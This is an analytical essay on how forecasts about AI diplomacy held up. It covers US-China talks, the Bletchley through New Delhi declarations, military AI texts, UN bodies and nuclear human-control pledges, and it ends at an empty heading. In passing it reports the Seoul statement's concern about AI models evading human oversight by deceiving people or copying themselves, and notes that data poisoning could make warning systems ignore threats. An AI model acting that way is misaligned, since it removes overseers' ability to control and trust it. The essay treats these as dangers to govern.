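# How Well Have Feasibility Claims in AI Diplomacy Held Up?

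## What counts as a feasibility claim, and how can it be scored?

AI diplomacy is the effort of governments to agree on how they will develop, use and limit artificial intelligence. Analysts, officials and technology executives often make confident feasibility claims, which are statements that named parties can or cannot reach a given agreement, ideally by a given date. The philosopher Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* (2018) that people use judgements of feasibility to set agendas, and stop considering a proposal once they judge it infeasible. Wrongly calling an agreement impossible can therefore keep governments from considering it for years, while wrongly calling one possible may lead negotiators to spend years on a text that no government will sign.

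Such claims are hard to score even after the event. On 20 September 2026, days before President Xi Jinping of China arrived in Washington to meet President Donald Trump, a Hindustan Times commentary, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), predicted failure. On the night of 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI and would open an incident channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

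The commentator looks refuted within the week, but a defender could point to the milder line under the headline, "Big progress at a summit of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping is unlikely". The full text of *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* also allowed that the two governments might issue parallel statements about shared dangers, which is close to what they did. A news report, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), described the summit as "short on breakthroughs". Both sides can accept every fact about the summit and still disagree about what the commentator had claimed.

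### The parts of a claim

To test a claim, a reader needs to know who is supposed to agree, to what, by when, and how firmly the speaker rules out or promises that agreement.

The parties in the September headline are clearly the United States and China. Claims about "the world" or "the international community" are less clear, because one reader may take a single abstention to make them true, while another may take a long list of signatures to make them false. Claims about groups also need care because, according to Southwood, showing that every member could do its part in a joint action doesn't settle whether the members could work together.

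The kind of agreement is where the headline fails. "Co-operation" covers an afternoon's meeting as well as a treaty with inspectors.

It has no deadline either, although the line beneath it points to the summit. Official promises can also be unclear about timing. The White House said the next exchange of the new dialogue would happen "by November 2026", while *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, said it would happen in November. A meeting in October would have fit the White House's wording but not Xinhua's.

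The strength of a claim's wording is the part readers most easily overlook. "Will scupper" leaves no room for doubt, whereas Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University whom the commentator quoted, was only "not that optimistic" about progress beyond a statement of principles. He thought agreement on concrete bilateral steps, such as a joint working group, was unlikely. No single event can refute "unlikely", because unlikely things happen. Testing such words fairly requires many forecasts, preferably stated as numbers.

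### Four different kinds of "no"

Sceptics also use the same words for different objections. Some mean that an agreement cannot happen. A fortnight before the summit, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote of a "prevailing assumption" that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is impossible (*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026). One real case of such cooperation would refute that view. Others mean only that an agreement will not happen soon, and an agreement five years later would not contradict their claim.

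A claim that something should not happen can be worded as a claim that it cannot. After the summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kratsios was stating a policy, not a forecast, so there is nothing to score. But when the speaker's government could block an agreement, its opposition is good evidence for someone else's forecast that the agreement will not happen.

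The remaining objection is that an agreement would not matter even if one were reached. The report that called the summit short on breakthroughs also called it heavier on pomp than substance. Only the governments' conduct after signing can answer that complaint, and for some time there was little conduct to examine. On 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

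Southwood lists confusing these meanings as a standard error in judging feasibility. People call a thing infeasible because they think it improbable, or because they think it wrong. The September headline's inference from distrust to failure has a related gap. Two writers had already accepted that the distrust exists but denied that failure follows from it. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. Whether distrust can defeat an agreement depends on what kind of obstacle it is.

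### Hard and soft constraints

The political philosophy paper *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) begins with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. It then splits this idea into two tests, which Hamlin quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017).

The binary test gives a yes or a no. An outcome passes only if the action that would bring it about conflicts with no hard constraint, meaning one that nobody can breach in any circumstances. The scalar test ranks outcomes by degree. Outcome O₁ is more feasible for agent X than outcome O₂ is for agent Y when

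P(O₁ | X tries, soft constraints) > P(O₂ | Y tries, soft constraints).

Soft constraints vary with circumstances. They lower the odds of success without reducing them to zero.

Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, describes what belongs in each category. Hard constraints are facts about what logic, concepts, metaphysics and the laws of nature rule out, such as travelling back in time to prevent the Second World War. Soft constraints include economic, institutional and cultural circumstances and other people's motives, as in Silva's example of American healthcare reform. Other countries already run cheaper and better systems, but political culture and vested interests stand in the way of reform, and persuasion and bargaining could in principle get around them. Feasibility also depends on the time allowed. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but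 might after a few years of study, so "cannot now" and "cannot ever" are separate claims even on the binary test.

Soft constraints include mutual distrust, electoral politics, commercial rivalry and the difficulty of finding an official on the other side with authority to negotiate. A forecaster who cites only such obstacles and concludes that an agreement is impossible is applying the binary test to evidence that bears only on the scalar one. Verification, the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement, is the most likely source of a hard constraint. If no measurement could ever distinguish compliance from cheating, a verified treaty would be permanently impossible. Hamlin's distinction between absolute and relative feasibility is a reason for caution even here. Space flight was infeasible relative to what people knew in the early twentieth century, though the laws of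 physics had always permitted it. The claim that nobody knows how to verify an agreement is likewise relative, and a new invention could make it false.

The philosopher David Wiens rejects the division between hard and soft limits. He argues that money, institutions and motivation are finite, so there are hard limits beneath the soft ones, and pursuing one goal uses up resources that another would need. Silva replies that resources belong to particular agents. A senator needs far fewer than a campaigner to move a healthcare bill, because the senator can vote for it. This reply seems right for summit diplomacy, since two presidents can create a dialogue by announcing one, while an academic who wants one can only write articles. But Wiens has a point about scarcity, since a meeting before the September summit had to cover both AI and trade.

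A harder problem is that the scalar test measures the odds of success if the parties try, while much scepticism about AI agreements is doubt that they will try. Southwood notes that Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, yet it could, so a very low probability does not make something infeasible. Southwood also describes a champion swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish is so severe that he cannot bring himself to enter the water to save someone. He would succeed if he tried, but many people would still say the rescue is not feasible for him. Wiens argues similarly in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that if an account assumes an attempt, it misses the obstacles that stop people from making one. A government that declines to negotiate over AI may be able but unwilling, like Australia, or unable to bring itself to try, like the swimmer, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

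This limits what any score can establish. If a sceptic's deadline passes without a treaty, the sceptic's prediction was right, but that does not show a treaty was impossible, because perhaps nobody tried to negotiate one.

### A ladder of agreements

The vagueness of "co-operation" has a remedy, which is to place every claim on a scale of commitment. Five rungs are enough:

1. Official talks: government representatives meet, acting as such. Meetings of academics and former officials do not count.
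2. Parallel statements: each government publishes its own account of what both accept, in its own words.
3. A joint declaration: the states endorse a single text without taking on legal obligations.
4. A binding treaty: the states that ratify it have obligations under international law.
5. A treaty with verification: the parties can also check on one another.

The September outcome belongs on the second rung. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese texts, which match almost clause for clause, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, where China's State Council wrote "AI". States need not climb the rungs in order. Washington and Beijing issued their statements before the next round of talks. A higher rung is not necessarily more important, since a working alarm line might prevent more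 harm than a solemn declaration.

People on every side move claims along the ladder after the event, which changes the verdict. Southwood calls the underlying mistake "substantive slippage", where someone judges one thing infeasible because a more demanding version of it is. For example, people dismiss a carbon-neutral economy because they are picturing one without higher petrol prices. In AI diplomacy, a sceptic with good reasons to doubt a verified treaty may end up announcing that no agreement is possible. If two governments then agree to talk, the sceptic can climb the ladder and claim that only a treaty was ever in question. Critics cheat in the opposite direction when they treat an agreement to talk as proof that a treaty was possible all along. Optimists can also be tempted to shift their claims. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on 12 September that a deal between Trump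 and Xi would not be hard and was "like a one-page document". One page could hold a treaty or a few sentences of goodwill, so a generous reader could count the September statements as that document.

The remedy is to assign each claim to a rung based on the speaker's original words. An agreement on that rung refutes a claim that such an agreement was infeasible. It usually also refutes the same claim about lower rungs, but it does not weaken doubts about higher ones.

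### Five verdicts

With the parts and the rung settled, each claim gets one of five verdicts. They apply to promises as well as denials.

| Verdict | A claim that an agreement cannot or will not come | A claim that an agreement can or will come |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The parties reached it within the period the claim covered | The date passed without it |
| Right when made but later overtaken | The claim was accurate about its own moment, and the parties agreed later | The agreement came, and later lapsed or lost a party it needed |
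| Held to its deadline | The date passed without it | It came by the date |
| Still standing | It has not come, and any deadline lies ahead | It has not come, and any deadline lies ahead |
| Too vague to score | The wording fits both success and failure | The wording fits both success and failure |

A claim's wording determines whether a later agreement contradicts it or overtakes it. A claim that an agreement will "never" happen, or is "impossible" with no date given, covers all future time, so one agreement in any later year contradicts it. A claim that governments are not ready at present describes only the time when it was made, so a later agreement overtakes it. A claim with an explicit date is settled when that date arrives, whatever the parties do the following year. Calling an agreement "unlikely" counts as predicting that it won't happen, but with a smaller penalty if the prediction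 is wrong.

Some claims cannot be scored. The title of Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don't count them out either", so no outcome of the summit could have proved it wrong.

The September commentary makes several claims that need separate verdicts. Its headline is too vague to score, because the announcement contradicted it within five days if "co-operation" means any official arrangement, but not if it means a binding treaty. "Big progress" at the summit is also too vague, although most people who called the summit thin would say that the forecast was right. Jiang's doubts are easier to test. He doubted that there would be a joint working group, which American officials had wanted as a body with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, and neither government announced one. He also doubted that there would be concrete bilateral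 steps, and the agreement to open an incident channel seems to contradict that, though he said only that such steps were "unlikely". The most confident sentence in the commentary is therefore the hardest to score, while a more careful expert is charged with a probable miss. To avoid rewarding vagueness, a scoring scheme should treat "too vague" as a criticism.

### Which claims get remembered

Even perfect scoring would not show how often sceptics are right, because the claims we can still find to score are not a random sample. People keep quoting a confident "impossible" for years after it is proved wrong, but they tend to forget the correct ones, which soon sound like common sense.

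The effect can be large. Suppose sceptics make 100 claims and 80 of them hold. If a later writer finds ten of the 20 failures, because others keep repeating them, but only eight of the 80 claims that held, the failure rate in the writer's sample is 56 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

People probably tend to overcount the failures of sceptics and undercount those of optimists. A signed agreement is news, and reporters go back to whoever said it could not happen. The absence of a treaty is not news on any particular day, so few people look up the sceptic who was right or the optimist who was wrong, unless the optimist tied a loud promise to a particular summit. Counting verdicts in a collection like this therefore cannot yield a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined class of past cases. A base rate requires a complete list of attempts, including the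 ones nobody remembers.

A claim counts only if it is dated, comes from an identifiable person or organisation, and was made before the outcome. This rule removes at least the worst distortions. The September commentary qualifies because it has an identifiable publisher and appeared five days before the outcome. The "prevailing assumption" that Thorbecke described does not, because no specific person or organisation is on record as holding it. Recollections that "everyone said it was impossible" fail for the same reason, and usually also because people offer them after the agreement exists.

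## Did countries sign the joint AI declarations that sceptics doubted?

Joint declarations are the third rung of the ladder. The best-known one on AI came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a statement about the dangers of frontier AI.

At the close of the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that some people had said Britain shouldn't invite China at all, and others "that we could never get an agreement with them". "Both were wrong," he said. He named none of them, so his recollection does not count, but the people he meant may have left earlier statements that do.

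### What the doubters said before Bletchley

Some people openly opposed inviting China to the AI summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of Sunak's party, did so in a Channel 4 News interview on 11 September 2023, headed *I don't believe [China] should be at the AI summit*. He also told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world", according to HuffPost UK. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, replied that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Researchers had the same argument in private. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* describes a workshop where several attendees saw a fleeting chance to bring China into global AI governance, and one disagreed that it should be invited.

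These are all claims about what Britain should do. China's signature does not refute them, despite what Sunak said, because someone can think it unwise to invite a government even if it would sign.

The former prime minister Liz Truss came closer to a forecast. In a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. This confident claim is about compliance and assumes that China might agree to something, so only China's later conduct, not its signature, could show whether she was right.

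Others were unsure. On the day the letter became public, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said he didn't know whether Beijing would send anyone. Four days later, just before the summit opened, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) still described China's participation as a matter of "controversy and speculation". An essay in China-US Focus, written some time after July 2023, said the prospects for China-US collaboration on AI "do not look particularly hopeful or inspiring". That forecast is too vague to score, because China and the US could sign the same declaration and still have poor prospects for collaboration.

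The record contains few confident claims of the kind Sunak described. No named person seems to have predicted, on a known date before the summit, that Washington and Beijing would refuse to sign the same text there, though people may have said so in meetings. A prediction that they would never sign the same text would already have been wrong, because both governments had endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019 and a call to action on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. On 20 October 2023, China's foreign ministry also said it supported discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. That statement appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements published by MIRI, an advocacy body. The collection is a good guide to what a forecaster could have read at the time, though a poor one to how often China says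 such things.

In August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote that China "ought to be" there but that US-China tension would keep military uses of AI "off the agenda", as UKTN (2023) reported. He was right about the agenda. The Bletchley text does not mention weapons or armed forces. A note at the head of the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, reproduced in Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

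The day before the summit, Global Times (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Chinese observers doubted it would produce substantial results. Their prediction is too vague to score without a definition of "substantial", although many Western critics soon agreed with it.

### What the Bletchley signatories agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

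The strongest passages describe the danger. The signatories accepted that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", whether through misuse or because humans fail to control them. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern. It was useful for the United States and China to agree on this, since governments that disagree about whether a danger exists have little reason to negotiate over it.

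The passages on what to do are much weaker. Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to build their own national policies, and to support a scientific network. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The text sets no limits on any system, requires no reporting, and provides for no inspectors or penalties. The only date it gives is 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again.

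Observers disagreed about whether this was much of an achievement. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the summit's progress "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement", because Britain had brought in China, Brazil, India and Indonesia as well as its allies. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) noted that headlines had focused on the "remarkable feat" of getting China, the European Union and the United States to sign anything together. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised "a clear lack of steps for regulating the technology". The forecasting site Metaculus had asked its users whether leading institutions at the summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" to AI safety, and the question (*Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*) resolved as No.

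Both reactions can be correct, because the first is about who signed and the second is about what they signed. According to Sunak's speech, every country present endorsed the declaration and promised to nominate experts for a shared scientific report. But the most practical result of the two days, an agreement to test new models before release, was only between AI companies and what Sunak called "like-minded governments".

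### Who signed the later texts, and who held back

Governments have since produced enough declarations to look for a pattern.

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI, launched February 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
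| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes |
| Principles on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 countries | No | No |
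| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | No | No |

China stayed out of six of these ten texts and the United States stayed out of three, so people who worried that China would not sign were partly right. But China was never likely to join several of the six. The Political Declaration was an American initiative, and the leaders of the G7 and a few close partners issued the Seoul Declaration.

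The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the best evidence for the sceptics, because it came from the same series of summits as Bletchley, only six months later. *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) reports that China took part in the talks but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland were also on the Bletchley list and are missing from the Seoul one, to which Mexico and New Zealand were added.

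The positions then reversed at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, where China and India signed the closing statement but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The United Kingdom had launched the summit series and boasted of getting China to the table. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61, presumably because a few governments signed late.

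The American government changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. In his Paris speech, Vice-President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI and criticised those who worked with China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). British officials objected instead that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The 2023 worries about Chinese participation would not have helped anyone predict either refusal.

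Some optimistic claims also fared badly between the two summits. Sunak had announced that Korea and France would both host summits "next year", meaning 2024, but France's took place six weeks too late, so his claim is narrowly contradicted. Progress on risk thresholds was more disappointing. These are levels of capability at which a model would count as severely dangerous without safeguards. In Seoul, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", and ministers hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. The Paris statement set no thresholds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who attended, said in the magazine feature that ChinaTechNews reposted that there had been "almost no discussion of safety". Donelan gave no date of her own, so her promise technically still stands, though that verdict is generous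 after two and a half years.

The United States and the United Kingdom rejoined the signatories at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. They and China endorsed a declaration that called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and listed several initiatives that it described as voluntary and non-binding. A day earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. His speech did not rule out signing a declaration, because he was objecting to institutions with authority over AI and the New Delhi text created none.

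### Military AI

The texts on military AI have lost support over time. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended in the short call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration there. China has not joined that declaration, which commits states politically, but not legally, to practices such as testing military AI systems, training their users and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

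At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries backed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not back it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to Reuters. The United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each would like responsible limits but fears binding itself while its adversaries go ahead.

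A sceptic who predicted in 2022 that the two powers would never endorse a common text on military AI would have been proved wrong at The Hague, but would have been right to predict that they would not keep doing so. Under the scheme's rules, a 2023 claim that the great powers now stood together on military AI counts as right when made but later overtaken. The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons are a separate matter because they concern a possible treaty.

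### The United Nations and the American refusal

At the United Nations, Washington has moved furthest. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among the co-sponsors. Governments meeting in Seoul two months later welcomed the resolution in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). In July 2024 the Assembly adopted, again by consensus, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The United States co-sponsored it, so for a few months the two rivals publicly supported each other's texts.

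In August 2025, again without a vote, the Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for governments and others. The panel is meant to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ten months earlier, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had pointed out that Washington and Beijing disagreed about the role of multilateral bodies such as the UN, and that such differences "may complicate efforts to find common ground". "May complicate" is too vague to score, but the paper had identified the right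 obstacle. The United States could stay out of the process, but it could not stop the panel because no country has a veto in the General Assembly.

President Trump put the objection most strongly at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He told the other leaders that "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" and "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). In the same remarks he said that AI had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two positions as opposites.

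The United States and China may be less opposed on AI safety than they appear. China's foreign ministry recorded Trump as also calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, though its readout mentions no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted. The article mistakenly explained Trump's abbreviation "SI" as "superintelligence", which could suggest that he opposes rules for machines far beyond human ability rather than for AI in general.

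Trump's statement "We won't allow that to happen" is both a policy and a forecast, and he has unusual power to make the forecast come true. If "globalist regulation" means binding worldwide rules that include the United States, the claim has held so far. It is much less useful for predicting weaker commitments, such as declarations and dialogues. The same government had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February and agreed to a dialogue with China in September.

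### Rival groups of signatories

On 26 July 2025, while the United States was withdrawing from UN processes, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, saw it as a "parallel-institution play" meant to challenge the AI safety institutes through which Britain and the United States had organised the testing of frontier models. Almost exactly a year later, Xi announced in Shanghai that the organisation had 29 founding countries, including China, and would work to standardise AI rules around the world.

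The organisation went from proposal to founding in twelve months, which is quick, and a forecaster who had dismissed the idea as a slogan would have been wrong. But its founding shows only that China can gather 28 partners, not whether China and the United States could share an institution, and it may make that harder. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not belong to both its AI alliance and China's framework.

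A Global Times commentary, republished by People's Daily as *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), responded with a feasibility claim from the Chinese side. It argued that countries would hedge between the two powers instead of choosing, because chips, data and markets bind them to both. That argument is reasonable, but the claim that the policy was "dead" is too vague to test. The commentary meant that the policy would be "diluted, circumvented or obeyed only in words", not formally repealed, and almost any alliance in history would meet one of those descriptions.

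France then tried a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

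Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This is an appeal, not a prediction. If it implies that such a framework is feasible by November 2027, that claim has not yet been disproved and has an unusually clear deadline. It is less clear what would fulfil it. Another declaration with a committee attached might count as a "framework", but "independent oversight" would go further than any text in the table, and the American government has said that it opposes global rules in any form.

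### Did vague wording buy the signatures?

Critics of these declarations say the lists of signatories are long because governments will sign anything that requires nothing of them. If so, the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether governments could reach an agreement with real requirements. The wording of the texts allows a rough check of this explanation.

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement are easy to compare because they are of similar length and come from the same series. Bletchley qualifies governments' commitments with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and twice makes policy depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The Seoul statement uses the first kind of qualifier once. It also names specific concerns, including models that could meaningfully help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons,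 and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers said they would work to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe.

The wording got tougher and China dropped out, as the critics would expect. But only three of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Seoul list, and the ministers still used soft language. They "recognize" a role, "plan to share" test data and have an "ambition" to develop proposals. It's hard to believe that this change in wording made China drop out. Beijing may have objected to something else, such as the prominence the statement gives to AI safety institutes, whose network began among America's allies.

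Vague wording is evidently not enough to get governments to sign, contrary to the simple version of the theory. The Paris statement of 2025 asked no more of governments than the Seoul statement had and paid less attention to dangerous capabilities, yet it lost the United States and the United Kingdom as signatories. One of the two complained that the text was not clear enough. The Paris Call of 2026 also leaves governments plenty of room for manoeuvre, and only six countries signed it.

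A fairer test is to compare how one government responded to different texts. The Trump administration refused the Paris statement, which included language on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the military AI principles in A Coruña. Two weeks after A Coruña, it accepted the New Delhi Declaration, which offered voluntary initiatives and avoided anything resembling global governance. The content of the texts does seem to have determined which ones it accepted, but these are only three cases, and the administration may also have wanted to please its Indian hosts.

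The critics' objection is strongest for the texts that both Washington and Beijing endorsed: The Hague in 2023, Bletchley, New Delhi and the UN resolutions. None of them includes a numerical limit, an inspection or a penalty. They do refute the claim that the two governments cannot endorse the same text on AI, but they are not evidence for or against the harder claims about treaties. The objection is weaker for agreements that are short but specific, because a single sentence about who may order the use of a nuclear weapon leaves much less room for qualifiers like "as appropriate".

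## Would China agree that humans, not AI, decide on nuclear use?

China's only agreement on the subject is one sentence from 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year earlier, a newspaper reported that the two men were about to promise much more, while legal and security specialists explained why China would not yet promise even this. These claims are easier to score than most because they have dates, identifiable publishers and a narrow subject.

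### Where AI could enter a nuclear decision

Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, the functions of command and control include watching for threats, planning, making decisions, managing forces and carrying out commands. AI could be used in any of these, but a pledge about one does not cover the others.

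In early warning, a model might sort sensor data and assess whether an attack is under way. In decision support, it might estimate an enemy's intentions or draft and rank possible responses. Giving a machine launch authority, the power to decide to use nuclear weapons, is the case people know from films and the easiest to renounce.

The first two uses also carry serious dangers. RSIS points out that little data exists to train or test models for this work, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats. Quick machine output leaves less time for deliberation, and officers under pressure may trust a recommendation because it looks objective.

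A pledge to keep launch authority with humans would not prevent AI errors from shaping the decision. If one model misidentified a harmless rocket as an attack, another ranked the possible responses, and a president chose the top-ranked one, a human would still have made the decision and the pledge would be intact.

The Western nuclear powers' pledges go further than that. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a deputy defence secretary as saying that the United States, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France and Britain joined the United States in a similar commitment. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and decision support. It allows AI in both but requires a person to stay involved.

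### The forecasts of November 2023

The boldest prediction appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, on 11 November 2023, four days before Biden and Xi were to meet at Woodside, near San Francisco. Citing two unnamed sources, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. They expected the announcement at the meeting.

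The presidents announced no ban. They agreed to hold government talks on AI, which *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) called "a modest deliverable". The two sides did not set up formal talks on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

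Specialists doubted the newspaper's story before the meeting began. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reported that experts questioned the word "ban" because there was "no sign" that either country would accept a binding restriction on its freedom of action in AI. American law arguably prevents a president from making such a commitment without Congress. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement. He said China was still trying to rival American efforts to set standards for military AI, and often refused to endorse "responsible" practices because it considered the term politically charged.

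Some people were optimistic, and they had a good argument. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called human control of nuclear weapons "the lowest-hanging fruit" for an agreement. "Nobody wants to see AI controlled nuclear weapons, right?" he said. "Like, even the craziest dictator can probably agree."

But some governments had already declined to agree. The first version of the American Political Declaration on military AI, from February 2023, included a non-binding provision on human control of nuclear weapons. Washington had removed it by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained why two days before the summit, in the same week that the newspaper reported an imminent ban. She said many governments had welcomed the provision, but the subject needed "much more discussion" and the United States did not want it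 to become a stumbling block. She did not name the governments that objected.

Lawfare's post-summit article made the most precise sceptical claim, that China "won't yet commit" to keeping autonomy out of its nuclear command and control. The article gave several reasons. The two governments seemed to have held few direct conversations about military AI, so even a non-binding statement was ambitious. The United States had already made its own pledge, so it would be giving up nothing new in exchange for China's. Beijing may also have distrusted the idea because Washington proposed it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. Trust was so low and verification so hard that a shared view "may take a while".

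### Ten more months of refusal

For most of 2024 the sceptics looked right. On 2 May Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, French and British commitment. Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." The Edge Malaysia reported him adding that such a statement would be "very welcome in a P5 context". The P5 are the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain.

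In September 2024, China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. The Biden administration tightened its own rules in October with a national security memorandum that prohibited using AI to get around existing launch protocols.

By that October, the public record included a failed summit, an unanswered appeal and a recent Chinese refusal, so a forecaster relying on it could reasonably have expected China to refuse again.

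### The wording of the Lima statement

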